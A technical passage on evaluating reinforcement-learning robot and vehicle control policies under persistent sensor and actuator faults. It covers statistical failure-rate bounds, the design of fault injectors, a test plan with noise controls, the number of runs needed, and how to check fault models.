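Results near the threshold also need care. On a similar task with a car, the TRPO-Lagrangian policy failed the test without noise, with a bound of 5.1%, and passed with action noise of 0.10, with a bound of 4.8%. The noise almost certainly didn't make the car safer. The measured failure rates were 4.6% without noise and 4.4% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance even with 10,000 episodes each.

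### The same bound for persistent faults

The Clopper-Pearson bound requires episodes to be independent of one another, but the steps within an episode can depend on one another in any way. An evaluator can therefore draw a gyroscope bias at the start of each episode, hold it for all 1,000 steps, and calculate the bound exactly as before.

The researchers already did something similar on the car task, where they changed the car's mass and friction or delayed its commands for whole episodes. These lasting changes weren't always dangerous. With a delay of five steps, the TRPO-Lagrangian policy's failure rate was 4.2%, slightly lower than without delay, although it lost about a fifth of its reward. The main text describes this policy as unreliable under delay, but in the detailed results it passed at seven of the nine delayed settings.

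The evaluator has to supply the distribution of faults, and the certificate covers only that distribution. Suppose the TRPO-Lagrangian policy fails in 2.9% of healthy episodes and in every episode with a dead motor. If 1% of the test episodes have a dead motor, the total failure rate is about 3.8%. With 10,000 episodes, the upper bound would be about 4.3%, so the policy would pass even though it can't handle a dead motor at all.

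A test can also cover fewer faults than it appears to. If an evaluator draws 20 random combinations of faults and runs 500 episodes with each, the 10,000 episodes include only 20 independent draws from the fault distribution. Even if the policy succeeds with all 20, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that it fails with less than about 14% of possible combinations. Drawing a new combination for every episode avoids this problem and takes no extra work in a simulator.

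### Where the existing tools inject faults

*Robust Gymnasium* is the most flexible of the recent tools. An evaluator can disturb the observation, the reward, the action or the physics in more than sixty tasks, though not every task supports every disturbance. The disturbance can change at every step, once per episode or at other intervals. The built-in random options are Gaussian and uniform noise, so the evaluator has to write code for most realistic faults. Some are easy to add, such as a sensor bias, which the evaluator can produce by giving the Gaussian noise a nonzero mean and a tiny spread. The real-world RL suite already includes frozen and dropped sensors, and *Safe-Control-Gym* includes step and impulse disturbances.

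In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) offer nine ready-made disturbances for testing fault detectors rather than policies. In their demonstration, a trained policy lands a simulated spacecraft, and each fault begins at step 166 of a flight that lasts at most 500 steps. For five of the disturbances, including dropout and delay, they edit the recording after the flight, so the policy never receives the false readings. They inject the other four, including a stuck actuator, during the flight.

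A policy test has to inject sensor faults while the policy is running, because a false reading changes the next command. Adding the faults to a recording afterwards misses this effect. The robot that stopped when its camera went dark, for example, would have reached its goal in a recording whose images were blacked out later. Editing recordings is still a reasonable way to test a detector that only scores recordings.

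Two of the sensor faults are also closer to independent noise than one would expect from their names. Dropout sets each reading to zero at random, with a new draw at every step. Even at the highest severity, an 80% chance of dropout, the average outage lasts only five steps. The "correlation break" is meant to imitate a mix-up between signals, but it shuffles a sensor's values over time. A real mix-up, such as two swapped cables, would produce a smooth signal from the wrong sensor, whereas shuffled values jump at every step.

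Mittag and colleagues found noise-like faults the easiest to detect. They scored each detector by how often it rated a faulty step as more suspicious than a healthy step at the same time in the flight, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best of eight detectors scored at least 0.998 for Gaussian noise, dropout and shuffled values. The best scores were lower for the stuck actuator (0.919), a gradual change in the lander's motion (0.869), delay (0.697) and a fault that appeared only when the main engine fired (0.636). The best score for a large lasting shift in all the readings was 0.997, so persistence alone doesn't make a fault hard to detect. These results come from one policy, with 20 flights per fault.

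A detector with a good detection score could still raise its alarm late. After the fault began, 334 steps remained, and the detector with the best average score took 272 of them on average to raise an alarm, because its threshold was very cautious. Evaluators should therefore test a policy together with any detector it relies on, and record when the alarm comes.

*Failing Gracefully* (Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) describes an injector that alters the simulated hardware, including motor gains and joint limits, instead of only adding noise to the signals. Changing the hardware can have a very different effect from changing the signals. Suppose a robot arm receives a command to hold a joint at 60° but sags by 2° under its own weight. If the motor loses half its strength, the arm sags by about 4° and ends up at about 56°. If the evaluator halves the command instead, the arm goes to 28°.

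Even an injector that works on the hardware can produce this error. MuJoCo, their simulator, stores separate multipliers for the commanded angle and the measured angle of such a motor. Halving only the multiplier for the command again gives 28°. Trying each fault on a single joint and checking the result by hand is worthwhile before starting thousands of runs.

Their design lets a fault begin suddenly or gradually, affect one joint or several, range from minor to critical, and either end after a set time or persist. This covers most of what a test against persistent faults needs. They list 19 types of fault, but the text names only five as examples of what the injector currently supports, and one of these is ordinary sensor noise.

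They also haven't published tests of learned policies with it. They used a conventional motion planner and tested how much damage an arm would do if it dropped what it was carrying. They simulated each of four routes 60 times, with a 25% chance of a drop in each run, so each route had about 15 drops. Predicted harm was less than twice as high on the worst route as on the best (0.430 against 0.236), but measured harm was about 20 times as high (5.6 against 0.27). A few hits on a valuable object could account for much of that gap. Some failures do far more harm than others, so an evaluator should record the damage as well as the number of failures, and will need more runs to estimate the damage.

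### A test plan

The list of faults should come from the machine rather than from the options in a simulator. Engineers commonly use *failure modes and effects analysis*, in which they go through the components one by one and write down how each can fail, what would cause it and what would happen next. Maintenance records and operators' reports help to fill the gaps. For a wheeled warehouse robot, a short list might look like this, with invented values:

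| Fault | Five severities |
| --- | --- |
| One weak drive motor | 90%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the commanded torque |
| Low battery, so both motors are weak | 95%, 90%, 80%, 70% or 50% of the commanded torque |
| Worn wheels, so speed reads too high | 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% or 20% too high |
| Gyroscope bias | 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 or 10 degrees per second |
| Distance sensor dropout | 0.2, 0.5, 1, 3 or 10 seconds |
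| Delayed commands | 20, 50, 100, 200 or 500 milliseconds |

Fault severities should range from barely noticeable to almost certainly fatal, to show where the policy stops coping. Testing only the most severe level isn't enough, because a policy can do worse at a milder one. The Purdue drone policy, for example, handled a stuck motor much better than a motor that had lost 10% of its signal.

Evaluators should choose when a fault begins as carefully as they choose its severity. Suppose a robot's 100-second journey includes one 2-second emergency stop. A one-second dropout that begins at a random time overlaps with the stop in only about 3% of runs, or nine out of 300. An evaluator interested in emergency stops should therefore do a separate set of runs in which the dropout begins just before the stop. Some faults should also be present from the start of the run, to test how a policy that compares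 new readings with old ones performs when it has no healthy readings for comparison.

Duration matters most for faults that can end. A weak motor normally stays weak until someone repairs it, so testing one long duration is enough. A dropout can last for a fraction of a second or for the rest of the journey, and the table uses its duration as the measure of its severity.

Each fault test also needs a control test that replaces the fault with independent noise of the same root mean square (the square root of the average squared error). Without it, the evaluator can't tell whether the policy failed because the error lasted or because it was large. For a constant bias of 1 degree per second, the matching noise has a standard deviation of 1 degree per second.

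For a weak motor, the size of the error depends on the commands. If the motor delivers half of each command and the commands have a root mean square of 0.4, the error has a root mean square of 0.2. The evaluator should measure the error during the runs with the fault, because a robot with a weak motor may use larger commands than a healthy one. Clipping shrinks noise near the command limits, so the size of the noise that reaches the motor is also worth measuring.

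The setting on a noise generator is an unreliable measure of a disturbance's size. In the CORE-RL tests on SafetyPointGoal, Gaussian observation noise of 0.05 raised PPO's failure rate from 10.6% to 29.0%. With a bounded disturbance of 0.06, which the researchers describe as adversarial, the rate stayed at 10.6%. The label alone would suggest that the second test was harder, but the researchers may have scaled the two disturbances differently, or the attack may have been weak.

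Shuffling can also produce a good control. The evaluator records the errors during the faulty runs and adds them to healthy runs in random order. The errors keep their exact distribution, including any spikes, and lose only their order in time. Shuffling a constant bias within an episode leaves it unchanged, so the evaluator has to pool errors from different episodes before shuffling.

If the policy handles the noise but fails under the fault, the persistence or structure of the error probably causes the failure, and training with lasting faults may help. If both cause similar failures, the policy is sensitive to errors of that size in general, and a better sensor might be the simplest solution. The pushing robot fits the first case because a held error harmed its performance much more than a redrawn error of the same size.

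The evaluator should run the healthy robot, the faulty robot and the noise control with the same starting positions and obstacles, so that a hard layout doesn't count against only one of them. A policy may also fail more often late in an episode for reasons unrelated to the fault, and healthy runs from the same starting positions show how often. One of Mittag and colleagues' detectors had a similar problem with timing. On flights that had no fault, it seemed to separate the late part of a flight from the early part very well, with a score of 0.812, because it was responding to the normal progress of the landing.

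The report should then list the number of runs, the failures and the upper bound for each fault at each severity. An overall average can hide a fault that the policy never survives, as the example with the dead motor showed. Separate results also let users apply their own estimates of how common each fault is.

### How many runs does this take?

If none of $N$ runs fails, the Clopper-Pearson formula reduces to

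$$p = 1 - \delta^{1/N}.$$

With 300 runs and 95% confidence, this gives $1 - 0.05^{1/300}$, or just under 1%. Six faults at five severities make 30 conditions, so the plan needs 9,000 runs, plus another 9,000 for the noise controls. Testing each condition at three onset times would triple both numbers.

Tests with thousands of runs are practical in simulation. The CORE-RL tests used 90,000 episodes for each policy on a single grid of Gaussian noise. On a real robot, 9,000 runs of five minutes each would take 750 hours, not counting repairs. Hardware tests are usually far smaller, and 30 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 9.5%.

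The 95% confidence applies to each condition separately. To be 95% confident that all 30 bounds hold at once, the evaluator can divide the 5% by 30, as CORE-RL does with its nine settings. Each condition then needs 637 runs without a failure, or about 19,000 in total.

Requiring zero failures can also reject good policies. A policy with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the 1% target, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. With one failure, the bound reaches 1% only after 473 runs. For its own target of 5% at 90% confidence, CORE-RL gives 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one and 306 with ten.

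CORE-RL suggests starting with a small number of runs and adding more only if the policy can still pass. This saves time but weakens the guarantee unless the evaluator corrects for it. Suppose the evaluator accepts a policy that has no failures in 300 runs. If it has exactly one, the evaluator extends the test to 473 runs and accepts the policy if there are no more failures. A policy with a true failure rate of 1% then has a 7.5% chance of passing instead of 5%. To correct for this, the evaluator can fix the stopping rule in advance and use slightly stricter limits at each stage.

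### How can anyone check the fault model?

All these runs measure how the policy copes with simulated faults. If the simulated weak motor behaves differently from a real one, more runs will make the results more precise without making them more accurate for the real motor.

An engineer can check a fault model by feeding the recorded commands from a faulty flight to the simulator, with the fault switched on, and comparing the simulated motion with the recording. It is best to estimate the fault's severity from one part of the flight and predict the motion in another part, because otherwise the engineer can adjust the severity until almost any model fits.

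Replaying the recorded *errors* is less reliable. Suppose a motor was at half strength during a gentle recorded flight and typically fell short of the commanded torque by 0.05. If a new policy commands full torque, a replay would still subtract 0.05, while the real motor would fall short by 0.5. Replay works better for errors that hardly depend on the policy's actions, such as spikes from a digital fault.

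Public recordings of faults are scarce. One of the better known collections, ALFA from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 47 flights by a small fixed-wing drone. In 23 of them the engine lost all power, and in the others a control surface such as the rudder or an aileron failed. Together, the flights include only about 13 minutes after a fault. The researchers imposed the faults deliberately, so the recordings can help check how a drone moves with a jammed rudder, but not how or how often rudders jam.

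Engineers can also impose faults on their own hardware, most easily in software, as in the tests that locked a robot arm's joint or fixed a drone motor's throttle. These tests check how the real machine responds, including friction and flexing that the simulator may get wrong, but the fault itself is still simulated. Testing with physical damage, such as a trimmed propeller or a worn gear, is more convincing but slower and more dangerous, so the most severe faults usually get the fewest hardware tests.

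Failure rates are even harder to check than the faults' effects. The ATSB counted three occurrences of the Qantas 72 fault in 128 million hours of operation. If such faults occur at random with a constant rate, three events are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 0.5 to 7 per 100 million hours. A new robot has a far shorter record. If a fleet has worked for 10,000 hours without a particular fault, its owner can be 95% confident only that the fault occurs less than once in about 3,300 hours.

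Reporting each fault separately also helps when it's unclear how common the faults are. The statement "with a gyroscope bias of 1 degree per second, the policy fails in less than 1% of journeys" doesn't depend on how often the bias occurs. An evaluator who needs to estimate the total risk, which does, can calculate it for a low and a high fault rate instead of trusting a single guess.

### Training to the injector

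A policy trained with a fault injector may learn patterns specific to that injector. Suppose a simulator represents every dropout by setting the reading to exactly zero. Real readings are almost never exactly zero, so the policy can learn to ignore any sensor that reads zero, and it will do very well in tests with the same injector. If the real robot's software repeats the last good value instead, the policy has learned nothing useful about dropouts. Similarly, a policy with memory could learn to prepare for a fault at step 166 if every training fault began there.

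The test should include faults that the policy hasn't practised. Khoshnazar and colleagues did this by locking a joint that had always worked in training. An evaluator can also use a second fault injector, written by someone else, with different rules for onset, duration and missing readings. If the policy does much worse with the second injector, it has probably adapted to details of the first.

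Repeated testing can cause the same problem even without training on the test faults. Suppose a developer submits 20 policies, each with a true failure rate of 1%. Each has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, so if the results are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes. The developer may believe in good faith that the last changes fixed the problem. Retesting the passing policy with new random draws would catch most of these lucky results, but it would not show whether the developer had tuned the policy to those 30 conditions. The evaluator should therefore also keep some faults secret until the final test.
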